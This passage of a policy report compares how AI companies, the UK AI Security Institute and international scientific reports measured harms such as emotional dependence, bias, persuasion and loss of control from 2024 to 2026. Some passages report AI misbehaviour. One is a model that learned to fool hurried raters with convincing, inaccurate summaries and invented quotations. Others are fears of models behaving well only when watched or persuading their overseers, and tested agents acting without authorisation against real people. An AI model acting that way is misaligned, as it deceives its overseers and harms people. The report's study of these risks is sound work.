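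The randomised comparisons are better evidence, and some of their results were surprising. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage disappeared with heavy use. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, dependence was more strongly linked to impersonal conversations, such as asking for advice or explanations. A company that looks only for romance and pet names could therefore miss a lot of dependence.

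The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, the group the first study suggests companies should watch.

### Users in mental distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many of its users had serious problems of three kinds: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It also compares the version of GPT-5 live in August with an update from 3 October.

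| Problem | Users showing possible signs in a week | Acceptable answers in OpenAI's test, August | Acceptable answers, October | Reduction in bad answers since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% would be roughly 1.2 million people and 0.07% roughly 560,000. OpenAI warns that these estimates could change a lot. Its classifiers have the same problem as a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is accurate.

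The jump in test scores is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. The company also defined a good answer, trained the model to meet that definition and graded the results automatically. The clinicians' ratings are more independent and show a smaller improvement, though they compare the model with GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion.

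The more lasting change was to OpenAI's release process. The company already tested new models on suicide and self-harm, and it now promised to add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, lists the two new tests alongside older ones for hate, extremism and help with crimes. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. OpenAI had released the August version of GPT-5 before the new tests existed, and ran them on it afterwards.

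The change could have had causes other than convergence with AI ethics. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI was also facing a wrongful death lawsuit over an American teenager, in which it denied responsibility. It also reports that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December, scored higher than its predecessors on all three subjects.

### System cards in 2026

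By September 2026 the tests had become more realistic. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated long conversations with difficult users and graded every reply, whereas its standard tests grade only the last one. This should catch some harms that build up over time, but not those in which every reply follows the rules. OpenAI also ran tests for users under 18, covering sexual content, eating disorders, dangerous activities and age-restricted goods, emotional reliance, self-harm and gore. It trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

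Anthropic groups its tests differently. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covers user wellbeing, child safety, and "bias and integrity", and Anthropic tested the same areas for Claude Opus 5 in July.

| Harm | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Better than the previous model in simulated conversations | Some answers worse than those of earlier models |
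| Other harm to wellbeing | Better on mental health and emotional reliance | Broadly similar to earlier models |
| Harm to children | Better in all six areas tested | Room for improvement in some areas |
| Bias | Absent from the card's seven headline findings | Broadly similar to earlier models |

Wellbeing has gained the most prominence, at least at OpenAI. Anthropic's cards regularly cover bias, the central subject of ethics research, but OpenAI doesn't mention it among the points that it calls the most important about Astra's safety. Tests for hateful content can't replace tests for bias, because a model can avoid slurs and still give worse advice to people with foreign names.

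These harms differ most clearly from dangerous capabilities in what happens after a bad result. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company's rules required safeguards at that rating, even for use by its own staff. OpenAI encrypted the model, initially restricted who could use it, and paused internal work that did not comply. The card's passages on mental health and teenagers mention a "safety bar" for the model's behaviour, but they give no score below which OpenAI would hold a model back.

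Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 even though some of their answers about suicide and self-harm had got worse. It said it had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's own app, and was working on a training fix for future models. Businesses that build their own products on these models would not automatically get those instructions. Results for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 were mixed. Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that the app's instructions again helped.

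Companies have good reason to set a stricter rule for hacking, because they can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt in an afternoon but cannot recall a stolen model that criminals are using to break into hospitals. However, a later fix cannot help someone who has already died, and the difference between the two risks doesn't explain why there is no stated rule that a bad enough result on suicide can delay a release.

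OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, covered one societal harm, persuasion, alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. A high enough score on any of them could block a release. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users. A high persuasion score could then no longer block a release under the framework, even though OpenAI was expanding its testing of harm to users.

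Methods have also begun to move between the two kinds of work. In May 2026 OpenAI described safeguards that help ChatGPT notice when signs of self-harm or violence build up over time, and said it might try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity. A method for protecting distressed users may therefore help prevent catastrophe, whereas Sharma and colleagues had taken an idea from catastrophic risk and looked for it in everyday chats.

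### Who chooses what to measure

While this research grew, several companies broke up teams that might have done more of it. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to work on generative AI. OpenAI also dissolved a safety team, Superalignment, in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. That team had worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

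These cuts don't fit well with the idea that companies simply moved money from ethics to safety. They also don't prove that companies do less work on present harms, because people who move to a product team may have more influence there, although a team inside a product group has less freedom to object to the product. The expertise has changed too. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who are the right people to ask about psychosis but don't specialise in discrimination or labour.

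A deeper objection is that companies choose which harms to measure and have mostly chosen harms to their own customers. If a lender's software rejects a woman's loan application, she would not appear in a sample of consumer chats, even if the lender built the software on Claude, because she never talked to Claude. The same goes for workers who label training data and artists whose pictures went into it. Much of AI ethics is about people like these, who are affected by a system without using it. Sharma and colleagues recognise part of the problem and recommend studying how users may disempower other people through AI.

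Companies also have a commercial reason to care about distressed users, who may sue or leave, so their choice of research topics is weak evidence that they have adopted the priorities of ethics researchers. This motive doesn't make the research dishonest. Anthropic published a study showing that users reward its chatbot for answers that may harm them, even though the finding reflects poorly on its product.

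The usual reply is that only the companies have the data, which is largely true for rare harms in private conversations. Nobody outside Anthropic could have rated 1.5 million of its users' conversations, and few users would want the company to hand them over. Outsiders can study volunteers, who can consent and answer questions about their lives. The MIT trial did this, although OpenAI supplied the accounts and its staff co-wrote the paper. The British government's AI institute has also run persuasion experiments with volunteers.

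Outsiders could still choose what to study, even though the companies hold the data. Anthropic has published its rating scheme and prompts so that others can compare chatbots, and OpenAI has released its classifiers for emotional cues. An outside body could instead choose the harm and write the rating scheme, and the company could run it on its own servers to keep the conversations private.

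## The UK AI Safety Institute and its change of name

Britain has a body outside the AI companies that can choose which harms to measure. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government turned its taskforce on AI models into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models, often before their release. Companies give it access voluntarily. The institute is not a regulator, and the companies still decide what to release.

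The institute's first remit covered the concerns of both communities. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control as subjects for early tests. Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy, persuasion, damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The government also suggested research on the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of AI on society. It wanted the institute to build on work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, and by Bridging Responsible AI Divides, the programme that Vallor and Luger direct.

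### Early work on bias and society

In his *Third progress report* (2024), Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, described its first major project as the "sociotechnical evaluation" of frontier AI. The institute had just hired Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who had worked with Weidinger on the risks of language models, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist. Hogarth also announced that Rumman Chowdhury, who once ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, would not continue as a research director. David Krueger, an academic on the safety side, left at about the same time, so the institute lost people from both camps. But Summerfield, who studies how people think, now led the research on societal impacts, and experiments on volunteers have dominated it since.

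Some of the institute's first tests dealt with discrimination. In one, which the AI Safety Institute (2024) described that February, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model recommend careers to them, as a friendly chatbot might. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less well off, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose career advice because bias in it could lower someone's earnings, a more concrete harm than most bias tests measure. They also repeated an older study of stereotypes in image generators and found that newer models produced better pictures but still showed the same biases. When asked for "a poor white person", some still produced pictures of people who mostly weren't white.

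These were demonstrations for the politicians at Bletchley, and the institute warned that it had not meant them as robust research. It planned to follow them with realistic user studies, focusing particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. The institute was therefore already shifting its attention away from bias a year before the change of name, under the Conservative government that had given it the broad remit.

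The institute also funded outside research on society. In May 2024 the government announced up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* explained that the institute had so far concentrated on models, but that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure around them. Lazar and Nelson had made much the same argument a year earlier. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) explicitly promised funding for sociotechnical research, and the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gave deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks as examples of the risks.

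In April 2025, after the change of name, the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced the 20 teams that had won up to £200,000 each. More than 300 had applied. One project would train trade union members in the risks of AI at work. Others would study models that can work out where someone took a photograph, the use of AI in court decisions, and false information that spreads after emergencies such as terrorist attacks. Several of these subjects would suit FAccT. However, none of the 20 project titles mentions bias or discrimination, although *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that the call for applications had invited work on both. One of the call's examples was bias in AI that emergency services use.

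### "The priorities they have always focussed on"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would have a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and one of the team's early subjects would be AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start.

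Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He wrote that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His department dealt with those matters through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce bias, and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system does what its supplier promises. Kyle (2025) gave a slightly different account in a letter of the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. He said that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", which suggests that the institute had not fully met those expectations before.

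In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He feared that nobody else would deal with harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that if the government took no interest in the data that companies use to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the biggest internet platforms.

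Kyle was wrong about the institute's remit. The founding paper lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination as priorities, in the same box as weapons and loss of control, and the institute ran and published tests of both kinds of bias. His account of its work was more accurate, because the institute had done little of the promised work on bias when the government dropped the commitment. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards. None of the posts listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* for the twelve months after the career-advice test is about bias.

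Some reports overstated how much the institute had dropped. Meyer wrote that it was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI running out of control. But the research agenda that the institute published in May included both subjects, and Kyle's letter warned that risks might come from "the models themselves".

### The societal research that survived

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, "societal resilience" and "human influence". Societal resilience covers what happens as people and organisations adopt AI widely, and human influence covers manipulation, persuasion and deception. The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government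 body is well placed to study.

The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the four subjects its societal resilience team began with: overreliance on AI in critical decisions such as running a power grid, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team also wanted to monitor jobs, education, healthcare and justice. It did not name discrimination, though discrimination could arise in any of those areas.

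Misinformation, the other "social harm" in Sunak's promise, received more attention than bias. Before the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users in a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters had asked a chatbot about election topics in the past week. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes subsequent experiments in which some people looked into political issues with a chatbot and others searched the web. Both groups ended up believing more true claims and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The institute published this reassuring result even though a security body has little to gain from it.

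### Whether AI can out-persuade experts

The largest body of surviving work is on AI's influence on people. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that nearly 100,000 people took part in the institute's studies of deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities in April 2025, so the government was now paying closer attention to this subject than OpenAI did in its own safety framework.

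*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who were good at changing minds. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The institute funded the project, which included four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026.

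| Human persuaders | How many | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They picked the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used more facts but were not significantly more persuasive.

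The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Surprisingly, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

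In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

When the team went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The setting also favoured the AI somewhat, because the experimenters stopped people from pasting in prepared text, and few voters will spend a quarter of an hour typing to a stranger about policy unless they are paid. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to swing an election.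 Repeated conversations might, but nobody has yet shown that the effects add up.

Both communities have reasons to care about these results. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that persuasive AI could concentrate influence in rich campaigns, or in the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. That is close to the ethics side's complaint about corporate power. They also warn that a misaligned system could persuade the people responsible for checking it, which is a standard fear in AI safety. The institute also treats the data as a security matter and does not share most of the transcripts, partly because somebody could use them to train a more persuasive model.

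### Attachment to chatbots

The institute's work on emotional reliance goes beyond what OpenAI and MIT could show with their trial, in which every group used a chatbot throughout. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled how strongly the chatbot encouraged people to befriend it. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, by set amounts to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, described feelings and claimed to have experiences of its own. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

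At first people found the friendlier versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the lead had fallen to 4. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a friendly version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and sadness grew over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. A moderately friendly chatbot produced more attachment than a very friendly one. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health. Companies that train on users' immediate reactions would miss all this, because the friendly versions did best at the start.

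A third of the 2,028 adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. The institute also followed a Reddit forum for users of the companion service Character.AI during an outage in June 2025. Posts rose to more than 30 times their normal rate, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep.

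### Why discrimination dropped out

One explanation for the pattern is that a societal harm stayed in the institute's remit if someone could describe it as a security threat or as manipulation. This explanation fits most of the subjects the government listed under societal impacts in 2023.

| Societal harm in the 2023 remit | What the institute did with it after the change of name |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Large experiments on human influence |
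| Psychological impacts | Trials and surveys on emotional dependence |
| Democracy and trust | Studies of voters and political information |
| Privacy | Grants to outside researchers |
| Biased outputs | Excluded as a focus |
| Systemic discrimination | Excluded as a focus |

But this explanation doesn't account for all of the institute's work. A lonely person who grows fond of a chatbot is not a security threat, and may not be being manipulated by anyone. In February 2026 the institute and the government's Future of Work Unit published a pilot study of how much AI speeds up ordinary office tasks, which has even less to do with security. The grants for union training and clinical AI don't fit the explanation well either.

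The institute gives a different reason for its choices in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It studies effects on society that are closely tied to what models can do, and leaves aside "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". In 2023 the government had wanted it to work on such diffuse effects. This rule explains why it studies persuasion rather than, say, data centres' water use. It can't explain why the institute leaves out bias, because the career-advice test measured a model's behaviour directly. That test also cost far less than hiring world-champion debaters. If millions of teenagers ask chatbots about careers, advice that depends on their parents' income could also do widespread harm.

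A better argument for leaving discrimination to others is that much of it comes from ordinary software, such as loan scoring, where an institute for the most advanced models has no special expertise. Judging what is unfair also involves political choices that a government might prefer to leave to regulators and courts. These points favour a small programme on bias over a large one, but they don't require ministers to rule the subject out in a press release.

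Politics probably had more to do with the change of name. The announcement came days after Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Meyer interpreted the change as an attempt to fall in line with Donald Trump. The mention of "freedom of speech" supports his interpretation, because the founding paper gave the institute no role in policing speech, but American conservatives often complained that AI safety was a cover for censorship. Still, this is a guess about motives, and British officials have not confirmed it.

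Judging by its remit, the institute took on both communities' concerns but later kept only some of the ethics side's. Since July 2026, it has been less clear which part of government is responsible for the rest. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* split Kyle's old department among several others and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Misinformation and online safety went to the culture department. The announcement did not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance, two programmes Kyle had offered as the government's answer on bias.

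In late 2026 the AI Security Institute described its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce them. That wording is broad enough to include discrimination, but the list of research areas on the institute's *About* page, which range from hacking and alignment to human influence and societal resilience, does not mention it. Much of the institute's recent output concerns loss of control and cyber-attacks, including an incident in which agents it was testing acted without authorisation against real people and organisations.

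### The American institute and the international network

The United States narrowed its institute's remit further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and on malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI. Lutnick also told it to defend American companies against foreign regulation he considered unnecessary, and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

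Ethics researchers lost ground in this change, but so did some safety researchers. Lutnick did not list loss of control, which is hard to call "demonstrable" before it happens. His instructions cover influence on the public only when it comes from a foreign adversary, whereas the British institute tests how American models persuade British voters. The instructions still describe the centre's remit, and its recent work fits them. In July 2026, for example, the centre and the British institute jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

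The network that links such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and by February 2026 it was meeting as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its job is now to agree on good methods for testing AI, which it discussed in Seoul in July 2026. Such methods would help in testing for discrimination as much as in testing for hacking, but an international joint exercise in 2025 dealt with leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The British institute's Australian counterpart, with which it signed an agreement in May 2026, is still called the Australian AI Safety Institute.

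## International scientific reports on AI from 2024 to 2026

The British institute also helps run the International AI Safety Report, a summary of research on advanced AI that the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the independent scientists who write it have full control over its content. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) was an interim version that 75 experts produced for a summit in Seoul that May. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors and came out in January. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February and dropped several subjects that matter a great deal to ethics researchers.

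All three versions deal with general-purpose AI. This scope leaves out much of what ethics researchers study, such as software that only scores loan applicants, although the 2025 edition mentions such systems for comparison.

A separate United Nations panel has a wider remit. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The table shows which risks have their own section in each version of the Safety Report and how fully the UN panel covers them.

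| Risk | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | Section | Section | Section | Covered |
| Manipulation of opinion | Section | Section | Section | At length |
| Cyberattacks | Section | Section | Section | At length |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Section | Section | Section | Briefly |
| Unreliable answers | Section | Section | Section | Covered |
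| Loss of control | Section | Section | Section | Covered |
| Job losses and wages | Section | Section | Section | At length |
| Bias and discrimination | Section | Section | None | Briefly, except on language |
| Gap between rich and poor countries | Section | Section | None | At length |
| Market concentration | Section | Section | None | At length |
| Environmental harm | Section | Section | None | Briefly |
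| Privacy | Section | Section | None | Briefly |
| Copyright | Section | Section | None | In passing |
| Human autonomy | None | None | Section | Covered |

### How the 2025 edition treated bias

The 2025 International AI Safety Report has eight pages on bias, ten on loss of control and eleven on environmental harm, its longest section on any risk. It counts biased outputs among the harms that were "already well established", and describes loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios". The organisations that wrote to Rishi Sunak before the Bletchley summit, where the report began, might have expected it to neglect discrimination.

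The section on bias covers race, gender, age, disability, politics and language. For example, it says a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi won't work properly if its developers trained it on data from mothers in urban Canada. In studies of CV screening, models often favored white women's names over Black women's, but sometimes Black or Hispanic men did worst. The section also notes gaps in ethics research. Papers at FAccT in 2023 were twice as likely to deal with race and gender as with age.

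The reports also discuss one of the field's harder technical problems, an "impossibility theorem" which suggests that software may be unable to meet every definition of fairness at once. Suppose a lender's software assesses 100 applicants from each of two districts, and 80 would repay a loan in the first but only 50 in the second. In both districts, the software approves 90% of the people who would repay, and 90% of the people it approves do repay. That means 72 good loans and 8 bad ones in the first district, and 45 good loans and 5 bad ones in the second. The software is fair by those two measures, but it approves 40% of the people who would default in the first district (8 of 20) and only 10% in the second (5 of 50). The lender can't make all three rates equal unless the districts repay equally often or the software never approves anyone who would default.

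The 2025 edition also includes a counterargument from some researchers, who find that software can largely satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and that reducing bias often lowers accuracy only slightly. However, no method of reducing bias is reliable, and some create new problems. For example, Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of the Second World War with diverse ethnicities, possibly because someone had tried to make its pictures of people more varied.

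The section on the gap between rich and poor countries covers exploited labour, another long-standing concern of ethics researchers. It describes the "ghost work" of people who label data for AI companies, often in precarious conditions. Some develop post-traumatic stress from the graphic material they have to look at, and the platforms that hire them move from country to country in search of cheaper workers.

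The charge of neglect is therefore wrong about the 2025 report. A fairer criticism is that much of its evidence on chatbots and image generators concerns their output rather than its effects on people. The report acknowledged that harm from discrimination is hard to prove, and warned that this may make it difficult for governments to act.

The 2025 edition also put bias and loss of control in the same category, "malfunctions", along with unreliable answers. The grouping makes sense because both can start when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The model may learn the prejudices of raters who come from a narrow group, or learn to fool raters who are in a hurry. In one experiment, raters had too little time to check summaries, and the model learned to write more convincing but less accurate ones, some with invented quotations. Safety researchers fear that a more capable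 system could similarly learn to behave well only while someone is watching. The edition discusses the prejudiced raters in its section on bias and the hurried ones in its section on loss of control, but doesn't connect them.

### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

The second edition has eight sections on risks, down from thirteen. Bengio and colleagues say they now focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They add in a footnote that this makes the scope narrower than in 2025, when the report "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The second edition also drops the sections on market concentration and on the gap between rich and poor countries, which the footnote doesn't list.

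The report gives two main reasons. The first is that careful analysis is most useful where scientists know least, because governments there find it hardest to decide whether to act now or wait for more evidence. The second is that other bodies, including the UN panel, were also going to assess AI's broader effects. The report notes that the Bletchley Declaration had distinguished risks at the frontier from concerns such as fairness and privacy.

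There is a good case for the first reason, because a yearly report is most useful for subjects that change a lot in a year. The 2025 edition listed ten abilities that might help an AI system escape human control, including persuasion and hacking. By late 2026, AI had been more persuasive than world-champion debaters, and OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Stereotypes in image generators seem to have changed more slowly, judging by the British institute's early tests.

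But Bengio and colleagues don't apply the rule evenly. They kept fake sexual images and fraud, which are well documented and don't require the most advanced models. They dropped bias, even though the 2025 edition had called the evidence on people who face several kinds of discrimination at once "nascent and inconclusive". It had also reported a newly discovered bias in how language models respond to African American English. A report on emerging risks could cover uncertain, recent findings like these.

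Some coverage of bias and privacy remains. A table of ways AI can be unreliable includes biased medical information and an AI agent that sent a user's private picture to another company's software. The table presents both as technical errors, whereas an ethics researcher would also want to know which patients got the worse information and what they could do about it.

The report attributes the narrowing to consultation, and its writers had full discretion over the content. The change came a year after the British government said that the institute, which provides part of the report's secretariat, would not focus on bias, but that timing is a weak reason to doubt the writers' explanation.

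### Jobs, manipulation and human autonomy

The 2026 edition still covers AI's effects on society at length. Its section on jobs reports that studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, although other studies found that job prospects were worsening for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also discusses whether income will shift from workers to the owners of AI companies. The 2025 section on jobs covered software that monitors employees and decides how much work they get, but the 2026 section leaves this out and covers employment, wages and inequality.

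On manipulation, Bengio and colleagues concluded that in experiments, AI-written content could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. The British institute's later experiments with debaters and canvassers have superseded that finding.

The new section on human autonomy covers AI companions, emotional dependence and the habit of letting AI do one's thinking. In one study, doctors' ability to find tumours without AI fell by about 6% after several months of using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took more effort or if they liked AI. This research on people using AI belongs to the middle layer of Google DeepMind's framework. The section takes up seven pages in a report on safety, compared with eight on loss of control.

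Autonomy is also the 2026 edition's best link between everyday harm and catastrophe. Besides the scenario in which AI actively resists control, Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that nobody is really in charge. The tumour study shows on a small scale how this might begin. If experts lose the skills they need to check a machine, they can't tell when to overrule it. The 2026 edition adds that many small losses of autonomy might build up until they damage whole institutions, but calls this "highly speculative". That caution is justified, because doctors getting worse at one task is weak evidence that a society could lose the ability to govern itself.

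### Who wrote and advised

All three versions had contributors from both communities. In 2025 the senior advisers included Alondra Nelson, who with Seth Lazar had called for sociotechnical safety, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known people to warn of extinction, were also senior advisers. All four advised again in 2026. The acknowledgements in the 2025 edition also include Shannon Vallor, who had warned against leaving safety to technical experts, and Geoffrey Irving, the alignment researcher at the British institute.

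Atoosa Kasirzadeh joined the report's writers in 2026. Her co-authors included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had helped develop the idea of gradual disempowerment, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Kasirzadeh has argued that an AI catastrophe could build up from many smaller harms as well as arrive suddenly, so the passage on small losses of autonomy is close to her interests. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, is a philosopher who has published on AI and human autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Prunkl may both have influenced the new section, although the report doesn't list who wrote which parts.

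Some of the writers changed along with the subjects. The 2025 group included Deborah Raji, known for her audits of facial recognition; Emma Strubell, who measures how much energy AI uses; and Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI in poorer countries. None of them was a writer in 2026. It is unclear whether they left because the report dropped their subjects or for some other reason.

Shared authorship shows that people from both sides will put their names to one description of the evidence. That has some significance after 2023, when researchers who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* publicly criticised the pause letter that had cited their paper. But it doesn't show that the contributors agree about how much each risk matters. They say they still disagree on major and minor questions, and the interim version had a page for "differing views". Each edition also carries a disclaimer that the report may not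 represent the views of any individual, including Bengio.

The lists also make the collaboration look closer than it was. Ninety-six contributors make 4,560 pairs, and someone counting shared authorship could count each pair as collaborators, even if one person wrote about water use, the other wrote about deceptive models, and they never spoke. Senior advisers had a smaller role than writers. In 2026 they reviewed a draft, as did companies, charities and government nominees, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Nelson's name therefore shows that she was willing to advise, but not whether she approved of the narrowing.

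### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up its panel in 2025 to assess AI regularly. The 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Besides computer scientists, they include Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. At least four members other than Bengio had worked on the Safety Report. The panel can't cover military AI, and it is supposed to inform policy without recommending any. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report, it announced that the first comprehensive one is due in 2027.

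The preliminary report covers seven domains: AI progress; its uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. Ethics and safety concerns appear in most of them. The panel estimates that people have turned pictures of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes. It also warns that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI.

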